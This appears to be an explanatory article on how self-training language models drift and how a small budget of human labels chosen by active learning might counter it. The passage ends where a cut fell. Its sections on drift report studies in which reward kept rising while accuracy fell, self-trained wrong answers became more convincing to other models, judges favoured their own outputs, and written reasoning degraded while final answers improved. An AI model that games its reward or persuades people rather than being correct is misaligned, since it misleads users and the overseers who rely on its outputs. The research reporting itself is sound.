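# Active learning from human labels to counter drift in self-trained generative models

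## Self-training, preference labels and active learning

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on outputs or labels produced by the model itself or an earlier version of it. For example, a language model can write several answers to a question, grade them, and learn from the grades without a human annotator. The method is cheap and scales well, but a model that misjudges its own answers learns from its mistakes, and the next version may judge worse. Over successive rounds, the model can drift, meaning that its outputs or judgements move away from what people prefer or from what is correct.

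Active learning is one remedy for drift. It lets the learning algorithm choose which examples people label. In self-training, the model labels most of its data itself and chooses a small part for humans to label.

The human-labeled part has to be small because human labels are expensive. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained models on human and machine-generated preference data, spending the same amount on each. Models trained on 200 to 400 dollars' worth of machine-generated data reached high win rates. On helpfulness, models trained on human data caught up only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and on summarization they did not catch up at any budget tried. These results are for labels bought in bulk, so they leave open whether a few well-chosen human labels are worth their price, as active learning assumes.

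### One round of self-training

The textbook version of self-training comes from classification. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, traces it to Yarowsky's 1995 work. A classifier trains on a small labelled set and then makes predictions for the unlabelled examples. Its most confident predictions are added to the training set, and the process repeats. A label that a model assigns in this way is called a pseudo-label.

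When a question has a short final answer, a language model can produce pseudo-labels by voting. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar et al., 2026) samples several solutions to each problem and scores each by the share of the sample that ends in the same answer. If seven solutions out of ten end in 42, those seven score 0.7. One of them then serves as the good example, and a solution with a rarer answer serves as the bad one.

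Essays and advice have no final answer to count, so the model has to grade them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters do both the writing and the grading. Humans came in only at the start. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions, plus 1,630 examples of grading whose scores agreed with human rankings. After that, a round went like this:

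1. A separate, fixed language model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each response out of 5 against a written rubric, three times over, and the researchers average the three scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. If the scores tie, the pair goes in the bin.
5. The researchers train the model on the pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

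The first such round yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942, all labelled by the model itself. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model from the first round beat its predecessor in 55.5% of comparisons, lost 11.7% and tied the rest. The second round brought a similar gain. The models improved on most kinds of task but not on mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually.

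*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) spells out the expectation behind the recipe, which is that each round should improve the model's grading along with its answers, so that the next round starts from better labels. If the grading gets worse instead, nothing inside the loop corrects it, because the grader is the only check on its own mistakes.

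### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

Each pair in step 4 is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Comparisons also suit human annotators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that in some domains people could compare two clips of an agent's behaviour more easily than they could score one.

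To learn from comparisons, a training method needs a rule that links them to some underlying quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a number $r$, its reward, and makes the probability that A beats B depend on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 judgements in 100 should favour A. Equal rewards give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one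 beats the other. The 27 judgements in favour of B need not be mistakes, since the formula allows for people to differ.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates these rewards by taking a prompt and a response and outputting a single score. Developers train it on labelled preference pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response (the winner) and $r_l$ is the score of the other (the loser). The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the loser one point higher. Once the reward model fits the pairs, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data.

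Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. They compare the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before preference training. The more training has raised the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ relative to the reference, the higher that response's implicit reward, $s(y)$:

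$$s(y) = \beta \left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives, for one pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

DPO trains the model to make the winner more likely than it used to be and the loser less likely, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. Yuan and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1. At that setting, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's moves the implied preference only from 50% to about 53%. To imply the 73% of the earlier example, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The probability of a long response is a product of hundreds of word probabilities,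 so modest changes to each can produce a shift that large, but the size of the shift still shows how hard DPO can push.

Neither loss includes the source of the label. If the model grades its own responses and marks the worse one as the winner, DPO pushes the model towards that response just as it would have towards the better one.

### The active learning loop

In the most common form of active learning, a large pool of unlabelled examples is available from the start. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) describes the procedure as a loop. The current classifier scores every example in the pool, a teacher labels the examples the classifier is least certain about, and a new classifier is trained on everything labelled so far. This repeats for as long as the teacher is willing to label more examples. Later methods keep the same loop but change how individual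 steps are done.

In active learning, the acquisition function is the score that ranks the examples. The oracle is whatever supplies the labels, such as a person, an answer key or a stronger model. The annotation budget is the number of examples that may go to the oracle. To test whether selecting examples helped, researchers compare the results with a random baseline, which is the same training with the same budget on examples drawn at random.

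Settles illustrates the gain from active learning with 400 artificial points in two overlapping clouds, one per class. When 30 points are chosen at random for labeling, most lie deep inside the clouds, where they add little information about the border between them, and the resulting classifier is right 70% of the time. Choosing points near the classifier's current border instead raises this to 90%. On a real task, separating baseball posts from hockey posts in an archive of internet discussions, the gap after 30 labels was smaller, with 81% accuracy for active learning and 73% for random selection.

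Lewis and Gale reported a far larger reduction, with up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling needed for the same quality. They sorted newswire headlines into rare categories, the smallest of which made up about 7 headlines in 10,000. A random sample of 500 headlines would usually contain none from that category, so random sampling was a very weak baseline. The labels came from keywords that the news agency had already attached to its stories, not from a person labelling headlines during the experiment.

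Self-training uses the unlabelled examples that the model is sure about, while active learning uses those it is unsure about. In Settles's phrase, they "attack the same problem from opposite directions". According to *Combining MixMatch and Active Learning for Better Accuracy with Fewer Labels* (2019), McCallum and Nigam combined the two in 1998, using a committee of classifiers to pick the documents to query and a statistical procedure to supply pseudo-labels for the rest. *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Deep Image Classification* (2017) applied the same division to images, with people labelling the uncertain minority and the network labelling the confident majority. The confidence threshold was strict in the early rounds, when the network was still unreliable.

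Researchers had already moved from class labels to preferences by 2012, though on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues scaled preference learning up to deep neural networks, training agents for video games and simulated robots. They based their way of collecting feedback on a 2012 method by Wilson and others. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better clip. The agent's reward model was an ensemble of networks trained on different samples of the comparisons, and the researchers sent the oracle the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. The oracle was a contractor in some runs and a program that used the game's true score in others. Selecting pairs this way made the agent worse in some tasks, and Christiano and colleagues called their measure of uncertainty crude.

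In 1994 Lewis and Gale ruled out letting the learner compose its own texts for labelling, because a human teacher would probably not be able to make sense of them. Modern language models write readable text, so the pool can now consist of the model's own writing, generated afresh in every round. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) built the loop around DPO. Each round draws a batch of prompts, has the current model write two responses to each, scores the pairs, sends the top-ranked ones to an oracle for labelling, and retrains the model. They used GPT-4 as the oracle because they considered human judgement impractical for the number of experiments they needed.

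Muldrew and colleagues left the unqueried pairs unused. Xu and colleagues use them, and define "co-active" preference learning as a loop in which every round adds some pairs labelled by an oracle and some labelled by the model itself. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) divide the labelling in the same way, using an ensemble of reward models. Prompts on which the ensemble disagrees go to the oracle, which in their experiments is another reward model, and the ensemble labels the rest. They train the ensemble only on oracle labels so that its own labels do not corrupt it.

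### A thousand prompts and a hundred questions

In a hypothetical example, a language model receives 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, it writes several answers, grades them, and pairs the best with the worst. This produces 1,000 preference pairs labeled by the model itself. The developers have the budget to have people label 100 of these pairs. Where a person disagrees with the model's label, the person's label replaces it. The developers then train the model with DPO on all 1,000 pairs, 100 with human labels and 900 with the model's own, and the new model begins another round.

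Suppose 200 of the 1,000 self-made labels are wrong. If people relabel a random 100, they will correct about 20, leaving 180 wrong labels in the training set. A perfect acquisition function would send them only wrong labels, and 100 would still remain. Real selection falls well short of that. In an experiment with a hate-speech classifier, *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) measured how often a purchased label, taken from existing human annotations, replaced an incorrect pseudo-label. This happened 27.3% of the time when an acquisition function picked the examples and 19.1% of the time when they were picked at random. At those rates, the developers in the example would correct about 27 pairs instead of 19. Eight extra corrections in 1,000 pairs is a small gain if each one fixes only its own pair. Selection helps more if the corrections also lead the retrained model to grade similar pairs better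 in the next round.

Two claims support collecting the hundred human labels. The first is that querying people limits drift, meaning that after several rounds the model's answers and grades stay closer to what people want than they would with self-made labels alone. The second is that querying improves calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 90% sure of its label on each of 200 pairs, it should be right on about 180 of them.

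A model can be well calibrated without being accurate, and the reverse is also possible. If a model labels 600 of 1,000 pairs correctly and reports 60% confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect, but 400 of its labels are wrong. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give an extreme example in which a model guesses at random among four options with 25% confidence in each. It has no calibration error and is right a quarter of the time.

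The opposite case, in which a model stays close to human preferences but is badly calibrated, is more likely in practice because of how training uses the human labels. Xiao and colleagues observe that preference training tends to make a model's preferences more extreme than people's. Where people split 70 to 30, for example, the model may end up near 100 to 0. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained one model in different ways on the same benchmark questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct answers, improved its calibration, while DPO made its confidence less reliable. A hundred good human labels could therefore bring the model's choices closer to what people want and still leave it overconfident in those choices.

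Many methods for picking the hundred pairs use the model's own confidence, so if the model gives a wrong label 99% confidence, that pair will probably stay among the 900 that no person sees.

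## How a model trained on its own outputs drifts

The effect of an unchecked wrong label is easiest to see on questions with a short final answer, where the model labels its own work by voting among its answers.

### A wrong answer that wins the vote

Suppose a coat costs 120 dollars after a 20% discount, and a language model writes eight solutions to find the original price. Three reach the correct answer, 150, but five make the common mistake of adding 20% to the sale price and get 144. The training program has no answer key, so it treats the most common answer, 144, as correct. It gives those five solutions a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0.

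Reinforcement learning then turns the rewards into changes in the model. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the others written for the same question and gives it an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all eight solutions. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the example the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each solution answering 144 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each answering 150 gets −1.29. An answer key would have given −0.77 to each 144 and +1.29 to each 150, so the vote reverses the direction of the update without changing its size.

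He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how far such an update can go. Let $p$ be the probability that a solution ends in the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training ran to its optimum on this one vote, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

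This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and $p = 5/8$, the odds of 144 rise from 5:3 to about 4.5:1, and its share rises from 62.5% to 82%. Two more updates of that size would bring it to 92% and then 97%. A real training step makes only part of this change, but the next step usually moves in the same direction.

As the share of solutions ending in 144 grows, the next vote becomes more lopsided. At a share of 62.5%, 144 wins an outright majority in about 65% of fresh sets of eight solutions, and 150 wins in about 14%. At a share of 82%, 144 wins about 96% of votes and 150 wins less than 1%. Once all eight solutions end in 144, they all receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the question stops affecting the model. By then 144 is a confident error, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high confidence.

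If the five votes had gone to 150, the correct answer, the model would have settled on it by the same arithmetic. He et al. proved that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. Both results hold whether the most common answer is right or wrong.

In practice, too, training mostly strengthens the model's existing tendencies. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. Instead of votes, they rewarded low entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. On 22 of the problems, the model kept its initial answer, right or wrong, and became more confident in it. Two of the other three went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong.

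### Rise and collapse

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit of free labels outweighs the harm from a few locked-in errors when most votes are right. They used three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training set held about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers, and the models wrote eight solutions to each. One run rewarded agreement with the answer key, and another rewarded agreement with the majority vote. A third run also used the vote but gave zero weight to every problem where the vote disagreed with the answer key.

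Under plain voting, the models improved for a while and then deteriorated rapidly. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels was already falling before performance dropped sharply, as would happen in a feedback loop where worse labels make a worse model, which then produces worse labels. Masking the wrong labels kept training stable. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and on a set of logic puzzles.

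Self-labelling alone cannot explain the collapse, because every label in the masked run still came from the model's own votes. Masking also removes the hardest problems, where most of the model's solutions agree on a wrong answer, and that might have helped by itself. But the run with the answer key trained on those same problems and did much better, so the wrong labels are the more likely cause. Masking helps identify the cause but isn't a practical fix, because anyone who can identify every wrong label already has the answers.

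Voting did improve the models at first. On six mathematics benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 14.7% before training, 32.0% after training with votes and 41.1% after training with the answer key. On the logic puzzles, voting raised the smallest model's score only from 0.8% to 3.6%, while the answer key raised it to 20.9%.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall on the same training problems. Early on, voting matched or beat training on the answer key. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the decline. The researchers tuned the training settings and tried five rewards computed from the model's own outputs, but performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Under the most stable one, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

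The model failed in different ways depending on the reward. When the reward was the product of the word probabilities, the model's answers became too short, since every extra word lowers the product. Rewards for low average entropy favour repetition, and the model padded its answers with repeated text. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade.

How soon a model collapses depends heavily on how well its confidence matches correctness at the start. In experiments by He and colleagues, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps under settings chosen to speed up collapse. They counted a model as collapsed once fewer than 1% of its self-assigned rewards matched those from the answer key. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers.

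However, wrong votes did not always lead to collapse. When He and colleagues trained the model on 128 problems or fewer, it stayed stable for all 600 steps, but it collapsed with 512 or more. They then trained it on 32 problems for which the majority vote was almost always wrong. Training reinforced those errors, but the model improved on two sets of contest problems it had not trained on. The researchers suspect that with so few problems, the model memorizes particular answers without changing its general behaviour. If so, wrong pseudo-labels reliably reinforce errors on their own questions, but make the model worse overall only when training covers many questions.

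*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines which reward errors do the most harm. Its basic measure is reward noise, the average distance between the reward a solution received and the reward an answer key would have given. In the coat example the noise is 1, the maximum, because all eight rewards are wrong. A softer rule would reward each solution with its answer's share of the vote, giving 0.625 to each 144 and 0.375 to each 150. That lowers the noise to 0.625 but still favours the wrong answer.

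Tan and colleagues also distinguished over-reward, which gives credit to wrong answers, from under-reward, which withholds credit from correct ones. To compare them, the researchers trained a small model on synthetic arithmetic problems and corrupted the correct rewards in controlled ways. For the same amount of noise, over-reward left the model worse off. Over-reward reinforces wrong answers, while under-reward weakens the reinforcement of correct ones. In runs where the model set its own rewards, the noise grew during training and shifted towards over-reward.

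Over-reward is largest where the model is confident in a wrong answer, and those are the labels that querying by uncertainty tends to miss.

### When the model grades its own writing

For essays and advice, the model learns from its own grades instead of its votes. The first results were encouraging. Yuan and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write and grade its own responses, and tested whether both its writing and its grading improved. Before self-training, the model ranked pairs of responses the same way as human annotators 78.7% of the time. This rose to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%.

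Over the same two rounds, the average length of the model's responses more than doubled. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that longer answers tend to get higher marks, so part of the gain may come from length. They also did not determine whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading, and two rounds were too few to tell.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports four rounds of the recipe on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, kept rising, from 11.0% after the first round to 19.7% after the fourth. The score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, peaked at 9.4 after the third round, then fell to 8.8. That drop is well within the margin of error, so it looks more like a plateau than a decline.

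They traced the slowdown to the preference pairs. As the model improved, its worst responses improved along with its best, and the two became more alike. The gap in quality between them, as scored by the smaller GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. This weakens DPO, because its gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, contains the term

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

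and if the winner and the loser are nearly the same to the model, the two parts nearly cancel. Training then stalls even if every label is correct. Taking losing responses from the original model as well as the current one restored much of the contrast and brought further gains, without any new human labels.

A model that has stopped improving has not necessarily drifted. Detecting drift in a model's judgement requires an independent standard to compare it with. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested for drift using grade-school mathematics problems. The model accepted or rejected each proposed solution without seeing an answer key, and its accepted and rejected solutions became preference pairs for DPO. Zhou kept the answer key out of training and used it only to measure the results.

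Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making a Qwen3 model answer in a short format with little room for reasoning. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while the share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20%.

The wrong answers themselves became more convincing after a round of self-training. Zhou had the original model, frozen before any self-training, grade wrong answers from before and after the round. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, and because it was frozen, more lenient grading can't explain the rise. Models that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the later wrong answers. Acceptance rose from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma and from 48% to 57% for Meta's Llama. In a control run, Zhou used the same algorithm but took the labels from the answer key. The gap between acceptance and accuracy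 did not grow, and accuracy rose slightly.

A grader can overestimate a model's accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the effect is limited by how often the model is wrong. If 20% of the answers are correct, the acceptance rate can exceed the accuracy by at most 80 percentage points, and the measured gap was 74. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was under 9 points. On a benchmark of factual questions that the model mostly answered correctly, there was no inflation. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen, three of five training runs showed the problem. Self-grading is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the model often gets wrong, though drift is not certain even there.

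Zhou also found a remedy that needs no human. The grader accepted 72% of wrong answers when merely told to recompute the answer, but about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. This works if the grader can solve the problem and the answers can be matched exactly, which excludes essays and advice. Self-grading can also work when checking is far easier than solving. He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to a puzzle that involves combining numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The accuracy of the rewards dipped at first, then recovered, and performance kept improving.

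### Self-preference

Another possible source of drift is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own writing above its actual quality. That quality is hard to measure. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a model may score its own answers higher because they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgement of quality from the score a model gives its own response, and counts only the remainder as bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that earlier studies often failed to separate self-preference from how well the judge handled the task.

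The bias still appears in newer studies with such controls. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models as judges, most judges favoured responses from their own model family more than a comparison group of humans and unrelated models did. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical conversations of four lengths, including their own. In all 32 combinations of model and length, the model ranked its own conversation higher than outside judges did, and 29 of the differences were statistically significant.

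It is less clear how much self-preference bias matters for self-training. Both responses in a self-made preference pair come from the same model, so a fixed bonus for its own style would cancel out. The bias can mislabel a pair only if it favours one response more than the other, and there is some evidence that it does. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists when judges mark against a detailed rubric and, on health and coding tasks, grows with the length of the output. In a loop where responses keep getting longer, this could make the labels favour longer responses even more, although the study did not test a training loop.

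*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies an extreme form of self-preference in a simplified model of the loop, where the reward for a response is the log of the probability the model gives it, so the most likely response always gets the highest reward. The paper proves theoretical guarantees for such loops and cites experiments in which this crude reward beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. As with voting, success depends on whether the model's most likely responses are also good ones.

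### Correctness, preference and diversity

Drift can affect whether a model's outputs are correct, whether people prefer them, and how varied they are. These need separate measurements because one can improve while another gets worse. For example, Yuan and colleagues trained a model whose win rate doubled while its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual ones. They attributed such changes to training prompts that had little to do with those tests.

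Drift in correctness is the easiest kind to measure, as long as researchers have an answer key that is kept out of training. They can track the accuracy of the model's answers and, separately, the accuracy of its pseudo-labels. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, pseudo-label accuracy showed the drift earlier. For a model that grades its own answers, the most informative measure is the gap between the share of answers it accepts and the share that are correct.

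Drift in preference has to be measured against human judgments. One measure is how often the model agrees with human annotators about which of two responses is better, on pairs it never trained on. Another is how often people choose the new model's responses over the old one's. Yuan and colleagues did this on a small scale, judging responses to 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model had written each one, and the later models won more often. Most win rates in this field come from another language model's judgments, but Zhou's experiment shows that answers trained to convince one model can convince others too. Human preferences can't replace an answer key either. In earlier work that Zhou cites, people, like models, sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer to a correct one.

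Drift in diversity shows up as falling entropy or growing similarity between responses to the same prompt, and it can happen without any grading. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares self-training to experiments in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's output, and small biases build up along the chain. When each generation of a language model trained on text from the one before, the range of outputs narrowed. Passing on 50,000 passages per generation slowed the narrowing but did not stop it.

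Losing diversity can be harmless at first. Early in training on votes, entropy falls while accuracy rises, because the model is dropping wrong answers along with the variety. The loss becomes a problem later, when all eight solutions are identical and voting can't help choose between them, or when two responses are so similar that DPO learns little from comparing them.

Some changes would not show up in any of these measurements. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Pope and two collaborators describe semantic drift, in which a model's words gradually stop meaning what they used to. Their example is a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Its final answers become more accurate while its written reasoning contains more mistakes. Someone who checked only the final answers against an answer key would see an improvement.

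## What human selection does to a self-training loop in theory

One way to stop a model from learning its own mistakes is to let people choose which of its outputs it trains on. Theorists have worked out the effects of this selection in a simplified loop, where people choose outputs in every round and each new model trains on them. This work grew out of research on loops without any selection.

Those loops usually end in model collapse, in which rare outputs disappear and the rest become more alike. Suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from the current bell curve and fits a new curve to them. The variance of the sample around its own mean is on average 1% smaller than that of the curve it came from. After 100 rounds about 37% of the variance is left, and nothing in the loop restores the rest. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), theorists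 have proved for many kinds of model that mixing clean data into the training set reduces the damage. The most catastrophic predictions often assume that developers delete all their real data, a point that *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025) credits to Schaeffer and colleagues.

### Refitting a model to people's choices

Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. A dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, and later models can train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turned this process into a mathematical model. In each round, the current model produces $K$ outputs, a user picks one, and the developer fits the next model to the picks. The user follows the Bradley-Terry rule, extended from two options to $K$:

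$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward that users attach to output $x$. Ferbach and colleagues assume that the next model reproduces the distribution of picks exactly. When $K$ is very large, the probability $p_t(x)$ of an output in round $t$ then follows a simple rule:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

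The denominator is the average of $e^r$ over the model's current outputs, and it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales, so after $t$ rounds the probability of $x$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$.

Preference optimization leads to the same distribution. DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate reward model, both maximize expected reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. The optimal distribution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which matches the loop after $t$ rounds when $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of picking are therefore equivalent to preference optimization with $\beta = 0.1$, even though the developer never computes a reward or trains on a rejected output.

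Suppose a model produces two types of output, A and B, half the time each, and users give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. With very large $K$, each round multiplies the odds of A by $e$, or about 2.72. After three rounds the odds are about 20 to 1. The shift is slower when users see fewer options, because some sets contain only one type and leave them nothing to choose between. The share of type A grows as follows:

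| Options per pick | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62% | 72% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 82% | 91% |
| Very many | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

By the third round, the model is more one-sided than its users in every row, since users would still pick B in 27 of 100 direct comparisons.

### Why reward rises and variety disappears

The update rule also gives the speed of improvement. For very large $K$,

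$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^r] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^r]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}$$

In the example, $e^r$ is 2.72 for A and 1 for B. Its average starts at 1.86 and its variance at 0.74, so the first round raises the average by 0.74/1.86, or 0.40. By the end of the third round, A makes up 95% of outputs, the variance has fallen to 0.13, and the next round adds only 0.05. The gains shrink because selection reduces the differences in reward that further gains depend on. For smaller $K$, Ferbach and colleagues proved a lower bound on the gain that is also proportional to the variance.

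In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, but even a small gap in reward eventually eliminates the lower one. If two equally common types have rewards of 1 and 0.9, users prefer the first in only 52.5% of comparisons, yet after 50 rounds with very large $K$ it makes up more than 99% of the outputs. The loop can't add anything new, so it converges on the best of what the starting model could already produce.

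### Biased selectors

These proofs do not require the reward to be a good one. Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as planes, cats and trucks. A classifier network scored the images, and a program, rather than people, made the picks from those scores. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the generator drifted towards producing only planes.

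A second reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the class proportions became increasingly unequal over ten rounds. Human selectors have biases too. Ferbach and colleagues note that the selectors for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of rated images, were mostly Western, educated and wealthy.

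Developers filter outputs too, and their preferences may differ from the public's. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, modelled a loop in which the developer selects outputs for training and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to keep and share. If the two sides have some favourites in common, only those survive. If they have none in common, the developer's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them. The developer has more influence in that case because the model trains directly on the developer's selection. Falahati and colleagues also proved that, when the two sides' favourites differ, no such loop can simultaneously preserve each side's separate favourites, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model.

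### Mixing in real data

Developers can also add real data in every round, meaning examples from outside the loop, such as photographs or human-written text. If real data makes up a fixed share $\alpha$ of each training set, the rule for very large $K$ becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the real data. Suppose the real data in the two-type example contains A and B equally. If it makes up half of each training set, A settles at about 67% instead of approaching 100%. With 10% real data, A settles at about 92%. Real data therefore preserves variety, at the price of holding the model back from what users prefer.

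Ferbach and colleagues showed that when users choose among $K$ options, the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if the share of real data exceeds $(K-1)/K$. That threshold is half for two options and three quarters for four. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that, under the same condition, the loop converges to a single end point from any start. Whether it always converges with less real data is an open question. With unlimited options and under some technical conditions, any positive share of real data is enough as long as the reference data includes some top-reward outputs.

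Real data also makes the loop less sensitive to errors in the reward, which matters because some labels in self-training are always wrong. Suppose users like two types of output, A and B, equally. If the model trains only on their picks, both types survive, but a tiny, constant error in B's favour would eventually eliminate A. Zhao and colleagues proved that with enough real data, a small error in the reward changes the outcome only slightly.

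Experiments support the theory only in part. In Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, when two thirds of the training images were real, the class proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. But *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bohacek and Farid retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own outputs. After five rounds, its faces were distorted and looked alike, even when 97% of the training images were real. One possible reason is that the theory assumes the model fits its training data almost perfectly, whereas a real generator adds new errors every time it trains.

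### Mistaken and divided selectors

Ferbach and colleagues assumed that all users share one reward function. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, added a fraction $\phi$ of malicious users who follow a different reward, $\tilde r$. For very large $K$, the rule becomes

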